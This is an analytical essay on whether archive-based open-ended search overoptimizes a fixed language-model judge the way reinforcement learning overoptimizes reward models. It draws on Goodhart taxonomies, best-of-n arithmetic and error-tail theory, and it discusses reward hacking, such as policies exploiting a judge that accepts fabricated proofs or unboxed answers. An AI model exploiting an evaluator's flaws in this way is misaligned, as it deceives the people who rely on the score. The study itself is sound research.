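# Whether open-ended search overoptimizes a fixed language-model judge as reinforcement learning overoptimizes a reward model

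## Open-ended search, interestingness judges and reward models

Open-ended search is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies programs that keep producing new and worthwhile artifacts, such as stories, robot designs, training tasks or mathematical conjectures, without a final goal. Such a program stores artifacts in an archive, makes new ones by altering old ones, and needs a rule for deciding what to keep. In recent systems, the rule is often a language model prompted to judge whether a new artifact is interesting or good. If that model stays the same as the search continues, the archive may fill with artifacts that score well but that people do not value. A similar failure occurs in chatbot training, where too much training against a learned score raises the score but makes the answers worse. How similar the two failures are is an open question.

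Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue for searching without a goal because an objective rewards whatever looks closer to the target, while the intermediate finds that lead there ("stepping stones") often look further away. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends lay close to the exit. A search that ignored the exit reached it in significantly fewer evaluations than one that rewarded closeness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that a system able to outdo people at discovery would have to be open-ended, since a fixed training set cannot contain what nobody has yet found.

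### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, an archive arranges short stories in a grid of nine cells, with three moods (comic, wistful, frightening) along one side and three settings (village, city, sea) along the other. A language model scores every story from 1 to 10. The designer cares about how much human readers enjoy the stories, measured on the same scale, but the readers take no part in the search.

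The standard algorithm for filling such a grid is MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). It is a quality-diversity search, which tries to find the best artifact of each of many kinds. The user supplies two functions, one that measures an artifact's performance and one that computes the features that determine its cell. The program starts with a batch of random artifacts, puts each in its cell, and then repeats a short cycle.

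The program picks a filled cell at random, say comic and sea, and takes the story there as the parent. The original algorithm then mutates the parent at random or crosses it with another; for stories, the program can instead ask a language model for a new version. Suppose the new version has no jokes and adds a drowned sailor. The program gets a score for it, a 7, and works out its features, which put it in the frightening sea cell rather than its parent's. If that cell is empty or its story has a lower score, the program puts the new story there and discards any old one. Here the old story scored 6, so the new one replaces it. The comic sea story stays in its cell, and the program starts again with another random pick. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a system that runs this loop on stories, using language models to vary, score and sort them.

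A cell's elite is the highest-scoring artifact found so far in that cell. It competes only with new artifacts in the same cell, so a frightening sea story that scores 9 can't replace a wistful village story that scores 4, and the village story can still become a parent. Mouret and Clune consider this a strength, because the search may reach a good artifact in one cell through artifacts from a distant cell. Within a cell, the elite's score can only rise, but the readers' opinion of the elite can fall as one artifact replaces another.

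Novelty search, the method that Lehman and Stanley used in the maze, drops the performance function. It rewards an artifact for being unlike earlier ones. The novelty of x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours,

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i from 1 to k,

where the neighbours μᵢ come from the current population and from an archive of past finds, and dist is a measure of difference that the designer chooses for the domain. If ρ(x) exceeds a threshold, x enters the archive for good. A dreadful story can get in as easily as a fine one, provided it is dreadful in a new way. So there is no quality score to exploit, but there is still a distance measure, and a search can raise that by turning out endless trivial variants which happen to sit far apart on it.

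### Why designers ask a language model

Neither a high score nor novelty captures what people mean by interesting, and researchers have tried for decades to find a formula that does better. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) reviews the attempts. The simplest treats rare things as interesting, but no two thousand-word stories are identical, so a story's rarity depends entirely on which stories the designer groups together. Another uses prediction error, which stays high for a page of random letters even though there is nothing to learn from it. This is usually called the noisy TV problem, because a program that seeks out the unpredictable will keep watching static forever. More refined measures are based on what a learner gains from an artifact, such as how much more compactly it can encode all its data afterwards.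 These measures don't reward static, because nothing in it is learnable. But they measure progress only after training, and a search has to choose in advance which of its many candidates are worth the effort.

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in a way that avoids the noisy TV problem. A system is open-ended for a given observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. They are novel if there is always a less predictable artifact to come, and learnable if seeing more past artifacts makes later ones easier to predict. The definition does not use the word "interesting"; interestingness enters through the observer's loss function, which determines which features of an artifact are worth predicting. The definition seems sensible, but a designer who needs a selection rule still has to specify what the observer cares about.

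*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that it has trained on a great deal of text in which people write about what they find interesting or boring. The prompt describes the environment, lists the tasks that an agent already does well, and asks which others people would find interesting to learn next. A language model in this role is an interestingness judge. Part of the paper's case against hand-made formulas for interestingness is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But the law also applies to a language model's verdicts, since a search that selects on them makes them its target.

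The judge's verdict starts out as a fairly good measure of interestingness, at least in mathematics, where it can be compared with human choices. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, had a language model rate theorems from Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics, and compared the ratings with contributors' lists of main results. Given the statements of one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same subfield, the judge rated the listed one higher about 76% of the time. Ranking by the height of the tree of results beneath each theorem, a strong single feature, favored the listed theorem about 73% of the time. A weighted mix of many features did so 78% of the time, and combining that mix with the judge raised the figure to 81%. So interestingness does not reduce to any one of the features, and the judge misses some of what they capture. It is harder to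 say how much of the remaining error is the judge's, since a list of main results is itself a rough record of what mathematicians find interesting.

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared how 12 language models and a group of people rated competition problems for interest and difficulty. The squared correlation between a model's average interest ratings and the human ones ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human sample. The best models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though on only 18 problems. But interest and difficulty were much more closely correlated in the reasoning models' ratings, with a squared correlation of 0.9 or more, than in the human ratings, where it averaged 0.47. A search that used one of those reasoning models as its judge could raise the interest score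 by making problems harder, whether or not people found them more interesting.

Both studies used models that are no longer the strongest, and better judges may match human judgments more closely. Even then, Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that imitating people is enough. The judge in effect predicts what a human would want to learn next, and it is unclear how well it can tell promising directions from dead ends in areas that human intuition does not yet cover, which open-ended search is supposed to explore.

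A judge is frozen if neither its weights nor its instructions change during the search. Its prompt may still include the growing archive, so an idea can score lower the third time it appears than the first, even though the judge is applying the same standard.

### Training and using a reward model

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback. The basic method is to train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls the reward model's signal "at best a proxy objective".

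Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked this out for summaries of Reddit posts. They showed labelers a post with two summaries and asked which was better, and gathered about 64,000 such comparisons. Their reward model was a language model with one extra output, a single number r. For a post x with preferred summary y₁ and rejected summary y₀, training lowers the loss

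−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

averaged over all the comparisons. The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Suppose readers of the invented stories preferred one with a reward of 1.5 to one with 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model had put the chance of that preference at 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Had the two rewards been the other way round, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed them harder. Only the difference matters. Adding 100 to every reward would fit the comparisons equally well, which is why Stiennon and colleagues had to fix a zero point afterwards.

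There are two common ways to use the finished reward model. In policy-gradient training, the language model, now called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores the whole text, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring text more probable. Over many rounds the policy moves away from where it started. This change is usually measured by the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is the natural logarithm of how much more probable an output is under the new policy than under the old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs and expressed in nats. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a KL penalty from the reward, partly to keep the outputs varied and partly to keep them similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

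Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. It draws n independent responses from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the top one. The KL distance from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. For stories, this would mean asking the same model for a thousand frightening sea stories and keeping the one with the highest score. MAP-Elites also keeps top scorers, but it generates new candidates from earlier winners.

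### Inflation and overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes a proxy score from a gold score. The optimizer raises the proxy score and has no access to the gold score, which measures what people want. In the paper's experiments, a large reward model provides the gold score in place of people, because human labels are expensive. Other work uses human ratings or an exact check as gold. For the story archive, the language model's score is the proxy and the readers' score is the gold.

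Suppose all nine cells are full and the judge and the readers both rate the stories 5 on average. After 200 turns of the loop, the judge's average is 8 and the readers' is 6. The gap has grown from zero to two points, which is score inflation. The stories still got better, though by less than the judge's average rose. After 2,000 turns, the judge's average is 9 and the readers' is back to 5. This later stage, in which the proxy score (the judge's) keeps rising while the gold score (the readers') falls, is overoptimization. Overoptimization always widens the gap, but the gap can also widen without the gold score falling, as it did in the first 200 turns.

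An inaccurate proxy can be harmless if it preserves the true ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Picking the best of n by this proxy cannot make results systematically worse as n grows. The same is true when the error varies but leaves the ranking intact. Suppose a judge gives a 5 to stories that readers rate 5, a 7 to those they rate 6, and a 9 to those they rate 7. Its scores increasingly exceed the readers' ratings as the archive improves, but the readers would approve every replacement it approves. Errors do damage when they change the ranking, especially when the judge overrates a trait that the search can easily supply more of, such as a twist in the last line.

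Gao and colleagues found that gold scores rose and then fell under optimization against reward models. But too much training against a flawed scoring system lowers real quality only if the flaw is of a certain kind, and knowing that a system is flawed doesn't tell us which kind of flaw it has. We should therefore be wary of the broad claim in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that such training will eventually lower real quality.

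Inflation and overoptimization also require different evidence. Showing inflation requires proxy and gold scores on a common scale at two or more levels of search pressure (how hard the method has selected on the proxy). A gap at the end of a run is not enough, because the judge may have been two points too generous from the start. Showing overoptimization does not require a common scale, but it does require gold scores from several points in the same run and enough readers to tell a fall from noise. Ratings of the final archive alone cannot show whether the stories were better halfway through. Close agreement between the judge and readers on ordinary stories is not enough either, because a search under pressure may soon stop producing ordinary stories.

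An archive's average gold score can fall simply because the search fills new cells with weaker stories. If five cells hold stories that readers rate 6, and the search then fills the other four with stories rated 4, the average drops to 5.1 although no story has got worse. A fall in the gold score can therefore show that stories have got worse only if the same cells are compared at both times.

Two questions remain. The first is whether we should expect an archive search that selects on a frozen judge to produce the same curve as reward models, in which the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The second is whether selection into an archive exploits a judge's errors faster or more slowly than gradient training does. Before testing, one could argue for either answer. Separate cells limit how far one overrated kind of story can spread, but MAP-Elites never replaces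 a story with a lower-scoring one, even when the higher score is undeserved, and it keeps generating new stories from those it has kept.

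## The argument by analogy and where the two cases differ

The main reason to expect an archive search to overoptimize its judge is an analogy with reward models. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The judge is a learned and imperfect proxy for what people want.
2. The judge stays the same throughout the search.
3. The optimizer works from the judge's scores alone and never sees the gold score.
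4. The optimizer can reach artifacts that the judge overrates.
5. Therefore, the gap between proxy and gold score grows with search pressure.

Zhang and colleagues drew this analogy when they proposed using language models as judges of interestingness. They expected any such model to show flaws once something optimizes against it, and suggested correcting it with new human ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. But their example was a task generator fine-tuned to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting. This is training, and it is a further claim that selection into an archive has the same effect.

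The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the four premises. A search could reach overrated artifacts and still raise its scores mostly by finding better artifacts. The argument also needs the assumption that exploiting the judge's errors is often easier than doing good work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes this assumption for trained policies. An evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, and training then favors whichever is easier to produce. Even with this assumption, the argument shows only that scores will be inflated. Overoptimization also requires that the artifacts selected because of the judge's errors be worse than the ones they replace.

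### What the two cases share

A reward model and an interestingness judge are both learned and both imperfect. Hughes and colleagues describe a "proxy observer" inside an open-ended system that guides the search on behalf of the true observer outside it. The proxy observer stands in for the true observer as a reward model's proxy score stands in for the gold score. The second premise, that the proxy stays fixed during optimization, holds for any frozen judge by definition.

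The third premise holds only for the simplest archive searches. OMNI (Zhang et al.) bases each task's sampling weight on the recent change in the agent's success rate, then multiplies that weight by 0.001 if the judge labels the task boring. A worthless task that the judge mislabeled as interesting would therefore get little training time unless the agent's success rate on it was changing.

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a search for recommendations, each of which pairs an item, such as a company to acquire, with a written reason for choosing it. In three of its four domains, a fixed language model judges quality, both to guide the search and to produce the quality scores that the paper reports. Those scores therefore cannot show whether the model's judgments differ from people's. In the fourth domain, which recommends children's books, the search uses the reader's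 own rating as the quality score.

Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise, that the search can reach the judge's errors. One of OMNI's successes provides little evidence for or against it. In a simplified version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could not do. Agents trained with the language-model judge did almost as well as agents trained with an oracle instead. But the list of tasks was fixed, so the system could not write a new task that happened to fool the judge.

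### A general model as judge

A reward model is usually fitted to a fairly narrow set of comparisons, such as the pairs of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. An interestingness judge is a general language model with a prompt. It was trained on far more varied text, so an odd artifact is less likely to be completely unlike its training data, and the designer can specify in the prompt what to ignore. Both differences suggest that the judge's errors are rarer and harder to find, which should slow exploitation.

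*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) builds on this flexibility. Its system breaks a vague goal into specific requirements and has the judge check them, which the paper says gives stable and effective selection pressure. This may well remove errors that come from vagueness, but a stable judge can still be inaccurate. The paper notes that language-model judges tend to prefer longer outputs. A judge that always overrates length is stable, and a search can exploit a consistent error like this more easily than an intermittent one.

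A general model also brings its own errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that when an AI judge replaces human raters, the training signal inherits the judge's blind spots. Mishra and colleagues found that many models gave math problems average interest ratings close to people's, but the models' reasons for finding problems interesting correlated only weakly with the reasons people chose. This mismatch may be one source of such errors. The agreement in ratings may not hold when a search selects for high ratings, because the search can favor outputs that have what the judge responds to but lack what people respond to.

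### A judge that compares against the archive

In reinforcement learning against a reward model, a trick that raises the score gets the same reward every time, so training keeps reinforcing it. An interestingness judge usually sees some of what the search has already found. In QD-Rec, the judge receives each new recommendation along with its three nearest neighbors in the archive and decides whether it is novel. A repeated trick should therefore stop working, which counts against the analogy.

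The protection depends on whether the judge recognizes the repetition. QD-Rec finds neighbors by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and each embedding covers both the item and the reason, so a stock reason attached to very different companies might never appear beside its earlier copies. The same could happen in the story archive if one hollow twist ending were used in a story set in a village and again in one set at sea.

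A demand for novelty may also encourage overoptimization. A policy can keep producing any kind of output that scores well, while a search that must keep finding new things has to move away from the kinds it already has. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, strong optimization tends to push policies towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable. A novelty rule directly favors unusual outputs. So comparison with the archive reduces the gain from each trick but may lead the search to new tricks sooner.

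The growing archive also complicates measurement, since the judge's scores may fall simply because less seems new. To compare early and late artifacts fairly, researchers would have to score both against the same reference set.

### A set of artifacts instead of a policy

The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting point during training against a reward model. The KL distance also measures that movement, so researchers can plot proxy and gold scores against it.

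An archive search with a frozen generator has no obvious counterpart to either. The generator's weights never change, so a given prompt produces the same distribution of outputs throughout the search. But the parents included in the prompt do change, and a hundred modest revisions can lead to a story that the model would almost never have written unprompted. Nothing in the basic algorithm penalizes this drift, which makes exploitation easier. Judge calls and generations are easy to count, but the counts don't measure optimization pressure well, because a thousand calls exert much less pressure while most cells are empty than when every new story has to outscore an existing elite. So even if archive search does overoptimize, we can't use a curve measured on reward models to predict after how many turns the decline should begin.

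Overoptimization may do less damage in open-ended search than in reinforcement learning. A policy that has learned a flaw the reward model overrates can repeat it in any response. If three of the nine cells in the story archive hold overrated stories, readers still have the other six. Having separate cells helps less if the judge's error is general, such as overrating twist endings, because it could raise scores in all nine.

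### Keeping the best or admitting the acceptable

*DéjàQ* (2026) evolves problems for a language model to train on and, as usual in MAP-Elites, keeps only the top scorer in each cell. When the judge is imperfect, this rule favors artifacts the judge overrates as well as good ones, and an artifact that is overrated enough can keep its cell for the rest of the run.

Other searches require only a "yes" from the judge. QD-Rec does this for novelty, admitting a recommendation the judge rates as novel without comparing its quality with anything. A recommendation the judge rates as too familiar must beat its nearest neighbor in a blind comparison. Under a pure yes-or-no rule, an artifact that narrowly passes is treated the same as one the judge greatly overrates, so the search isn't rewarded for finding larger errors. Inflation should therefore be slower than under a rule that keeps the maximum.

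But a "yes" may be easy to get. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) asked GPT-4o for a one-word answer on whether images were interesting. The model and the human raters mostly agreed, largely because both found almost every image interesting. A search with such a judge would barely select at all. Its archive might be full of dull things, but that would not be a sign of overoptimization, because they would have been dull from the start.

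### Variation by a language model

Random mutation can produce nearly anything, including nonsense that happens to score well. A language model asked to revise a story usually returns another readable story, so a search that uses one to make its changes avoids many of the texts that the judge would score wrongly.

*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) indicates that the effect of a judge's flaw depends on its exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces the flawed pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The evidence comes from trained policies rather than open-ended search. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems with a language-model judge's verdict as the only reward. As a check, they built a judge that accepted every answer written without the usual box around it. Exploitation of this judge began at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples.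 But a policy with no preparatory training in leaving out the box did so only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never came to exploit the judge.

Low exposure protects short searches better than long ones. A QD-Rec run makes 1,000 proposals. If a flawed pattern turned up as rarely as in that experiment, the chance of it appearing at least once would be about one in fifteen. In a search of a million proposals, it would appear about 65 times, though the rate will differ from task to task. A flaw may also need fewer encounters to spread through an archive than through a policy, since a single accepted artifact stays available as a parent and its offspring may inherit the flaw.

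The generator's pull towards ordinary text doesn't protect against flaws in the judge that ordinary text can exploit. If language models tend to write smooth, empty prose and to overrate it, such prose will often reach the judge from the first turn. Ishida and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than their generators because models may favor their own kind of output. We should therefore expect exploited judges in text archives to reward plausible, hollow work more often than gibberish.

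The generator may protect the judge by keeping the search close to ordinary text, but this conflicts with the search's need for novelty. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be endlessly novel to an observer who has learned to predict that data. They suggest that putting earlier discoveries in the model's prompt could help it combine ideas in new ways, given some external measure of validity. The better this works, the further the search moves from ordinary text and the less the generator protects the judge.

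### Deciding what counts as gold

All this assumes that a gold score exists. That is harder to establish for interestingness than for most targets, because people disagree about what is interesting. Mishra and colleagues compared sets of judgments by the average distance that ratings on a 100-point scale would have to move to turn one set into another. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human sample, but between 15.6 and 21.9 points when 11 of the 12 models were compared with people, so even models that came close to the human average mostly failed to match the spread of human ratings. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also found that people agreed less about the diversity of stories than about their quality.

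An average rating can miss what a designer cares about. Suppose three of ten readers give a story a 10 and the other seven give it a 3. Its average is 5.1, below that of a story everyone rates 6. A publisher might prefer the story with the higher average, while someone collecting stepping stones might prefer the one a few people find extraordinary. If a search replaced that story with the one rated 6, the average would rise even though the collector would consider the result worse.

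Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*. They recreated Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring, but replaced the human users with vision-language models. The models' choices led to results clearly different from the historical collection, but calling those results worse requires a further judgment. A different group of people might also have bred a different collection.

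People's tastes also change, and Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that they may adapt to what machines produce. If readers come to like what the judge scores highly, the measured gap will shrink even if the stories don't improve. If they grow tired of the archive, the gap will widen even if the stories are as good as before. Researchers can control for some of this by having the same people rate early and late artifacts together, in random order, with the same neighbors the judge was given, but they still have to choose the raters. These problems make exploitation harder to demonstrate, but they don't make a judge easier or harder to exploit.

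### How far the analogy reaches

Researchers on the safety of open-ended systems often stress how these systems differ from ordinary machine learning. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish a designer's ideal objective from the explicit incentives that drive the search. In ordinary machine learning, the incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the objective. In open-ended search, it is often a guess about which conditions will lead to good results, much as competition to survive and reproduce eventually led to human intelligence. They suspect that this indirectness makes such systems harder to control. Sheth and colleagues go further, arguing that open-ended AI "fundamentally departs" from the usual alignment problem because it does not optimize a fixed, explicit objective.

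That is a good objection to treating all open-ended search like reward-model training, but it is much weaker when a frozen judge decides what to keep. A designer who asks a language model to pick what people would find interesting has translated the ideal objective into a proxy about as directly as one who trains a reward model. The evaluator is fixed, even if its judgments depend on the archive. Sheth and colleagues themselves warn that models of interestingness may be misaligned proxies, and that systems using them may produce work that is novel but uninformative, misleading or repetitive. Ecoffet and colleagues had proposed testing whether the preference models used in reinforcement learning could also guide open-ended evolution. If they can, their known weaknesses are relevant to open-ended search too.

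Rohin Shah, who reviewed that paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, expected open-ended search to have the same kinds of safety problems as deep reinforcement learning, but expected their difficulty to differ. Shah was discussing whole research programs for building general AI, so his remark can't settle a question about judges. It does capture the strongest argument for the analogy, which is that a search that repeatedly selects on a flawed score has the same basic problem whether it updates weights or stores artifacts.

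*SpecBench* (2026) offers some support from coding agents that search for programs that score well on validation tests. Longer search did not reliably close the gap between proxy and real performance, and the most severe cases often got worse. However, the proxy was a set of tests, not a language model's opinion.

The strongest argument against the analogy is that, although the judge has flaws, the search will not exploit them often or for long. Fluent generators rarely produce the strangest exploits, repeated exploits no longer seem new when compared with the archive, and yes-or-no admission gives no bonus for large errors. This argument is strong when searches are short and archives are varied. It is much weaker for long searches that keep the highest-scoring output, especially if the generator tends to produce the same empty prose that the judge scores highly. We should expect at least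 some score inflation in those searches. It is less certain that gold scores would then fall, and the analogy alone is not enough to settle the question.

| What to measure | Prediction if the analogy holds | Prediction if the differences dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between judge and readers in a longer search | Keeps widening | Levels off as old tricks become stale |
| Readers' scores within the same cells | Rise, peak and fall | Rise and level off |
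| Flaws in the final archive | The same few tricks in many cells | Scattered flaws that vary between cells |
| Yes-or-no admission instead of keeping the maximum | Delays inflation | Prevents most inflation |
| A generator that rarely produces the flawed pattern | Delays exploitation | Prevents exploitation in practice |

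## What theory predicts when a search selects on an imperfect score

Selecting on a flawed score almost always widens the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Whether the gold score also falls depends on the pattern of the judge's errors, and some of this dependence follows from simple arithmetic. Most of the theory covers best-of-n sampling. Open-ended search also divides its archive into cells, which changes the theory's predictions less than one might expect, and breeds candidates from earlier winners, which can change them a lot.

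### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of "Goodhart effect," in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

Regressional effects come from noise. If the judge's score is the story's quality plus some random error, a story with a very high score is probably good, but its error was probably also positive. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.

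Extremal effects occur when selection pushes artifacts into a region where the earlier relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, vivid detail may go with quality in ordinary stories, but a search can produce stories that are nothing but detail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

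Causal effects occur when someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. Suppose careful writers tend to name their minor characters, so that names are a sign of care. A search that adds names to a careless story raises the story's score without making the writing more careful.

Adversarial effects require another agent that has its own goals and exploits the chosen measure. Random mutation has no goals, so these effects matter only if the generator can deliberately target the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

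*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind on this list seems to be just the irreducible error of an imperfect correlation, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection is fair, and it matches the difference between score inflation and overoptimization, because simple regressional noise inflates the score but does not by itself make the gold score fall.

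### Independent noise inflates scores without lowering quality

Suppose an artifact's gold score and the judge's error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest proxy score among 100 artifacts averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. The gold score and the error have equal variance, so each contributes half of that on average, and the selected artifact's expected gold score is about 1.77.

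| Independent draws | Proxy score of the winner | Gold score of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

The gap between the winner's imperfect score and its gold score keeps growing with more draws, but the gold score never falls. If a designer noticed that the winner of 100,000 draws was overrated by three points and went back to 100 draws for safety, the search would produce worse artifacts.

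More search would still raise the gold score if the judge were noisier, though by less. In Gao and colleagues' general formula, the gold score's share of any gain is its variance divided by the total variance. If the error had three times the standard deviation of quality, that share would be one tenth, and the best of 100 would have a proxy score of 7.93 and a gold score of 0.79. But Gao and colleagues observed falling gold scores, so they concluded that their reward models must have had errors of another sort, and they mostly blamed extremal effects.

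This arithmetic shows that the rise and fall can't be inevitable for every imperfect proxy, because it doesn't happen with this one. That limits how broadly we should read *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which calls the pattern an inevitable property of a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the same work also describes conditions under which the true reward improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then improves.

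### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality can fall as selection gets stronger if the judge occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When the score is the sum of quality and error and both are light-tailed, a very high score usually means that both are fairly large. But if the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from a huge error, and then it carries almost no information about quality.

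*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about accepting only artifacts whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, assuming that quality and error are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average gold score of the accepted artifacts returns to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average gold score rises without limit. The paper also proves that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error, because some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and are no better than it.

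For someone running a search, the path to the limit matters more than the limit itself. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyzed cases where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the gold score rises to a plateau. They call this weak Goodhart, because further optimization is useless but harmless. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, the gold score rises, then falls sharply and ends where it would have been with no selection. They call this strong Goodhart. Even a score that correlates well with the goal can select a poor candidate. In a toy simulation of a content recommender, they drew 100,000 settings for the algorithm and scored each by a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the setting it ranked highest scored only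 986 on the goal, against 56,539 for the best one available.

A rising curve can still fall later. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, simulated best-of-n with bounded quality and errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, the gold score began to fall within 512 draws in every setting. With 30, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it too must eventually return to the average without selection. They also proved that no finite pool of candidates can show that quality will keep improving beyond the pool's size.

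To test whether judges' errors are heavy-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models and searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The results were consistent with light tails, although those for one set of random sequences were ambiguous. An interestingness judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't be wrong by more than nine points, so strictly speaking its errors can't have heavy tails.

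A limited scoring scale offers less protection against overoptimization than it seems to, because best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank. Compressing an unlimited scale into a limited one leaves the winner unchanged unless it creates ties. Ties matter in MAP-Elites because no story can outscore one that already has the maximum score of 10. A coarse scale therefore ends the competition in a cell early and keeps whichever story reached the top score first. A judge that compares two stories directly has no such ceiling.

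### Errors that depend on quality

The analysis so far assumes that the judge is equally unreliable about good and bad work. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is the assumption that fails in real reward models, and that dependence between error and quality explains why gold scores fall even though the tails look light.

Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can lower quality even when every error is normally distributed, if the spread of the errors varies with quality. As n grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the quality level where the errors are spread most widely. If the judge is least reliable about the worst artifacts, best-of-n ends up doing worse than random choice. In one simulated case where the gold score fell, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a standard accuracy test would not have given much warning.

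Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the turn comes. They divide responses into correct and incorrect ones, each with normally distributed proxy scores. If the correct ones have the higher mean, μ₁ > μ₀, but the incorrect ones have the wider spread, σ₀ > σ₁, accuracy first improves and then declines. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

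n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)].

Suppose a judge scores stories on a scale with no upper limit. Good stories have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while hollow ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The best hollow story begins to outscore the best good one at about 260 draws. If the hollow stories' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, this happens at about 270,000. The formula is only a leading-order approximation and does not locate the exact peak, but a difference in spread that hardly anyone would notice in a validation set really can move the turning point a thousandfold. So theory can predict that a particular kind of error will cause a fall in quality and still be nearly useless for predicting when it will happen.

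An interestingness judge might make errors of this kind, giving similar scores to competent, conventional artifacts but either a 2 or a 9 to pretentious nonsense. This is a guess, and the evidence from reward models is mixed. Gui and colleagues examined real candidate pools from several domains and found few failures in the upper tail, all of them in code generation. But those pools had only 32 responses per prompt, so they are a weak test for a search that might call its judge a hundred thousand times.

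### How overrated the winner can be

Even without knowing the shape of the curve, we can bound the inflation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, assume that the judge's errors average zero apart from a constant offset b, and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. If a search scores K candidates and keeps the top one, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most

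b + √(2v log K).

With b = 0 and v = 1, the bound is 3.03 for 100 candidates and 4.80 for 100,000. The gaps in the normal example were 1.77 and 3.10, so the bound is loose but grows roughly as the gap does. Squaring the number of candidates raises the error term by only 41%. A similar bound, 2√(2v log K), applies to how much worse the chosen candidate is than the best one in the pool. The offset drops out of that bound because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which candidate is chosen.

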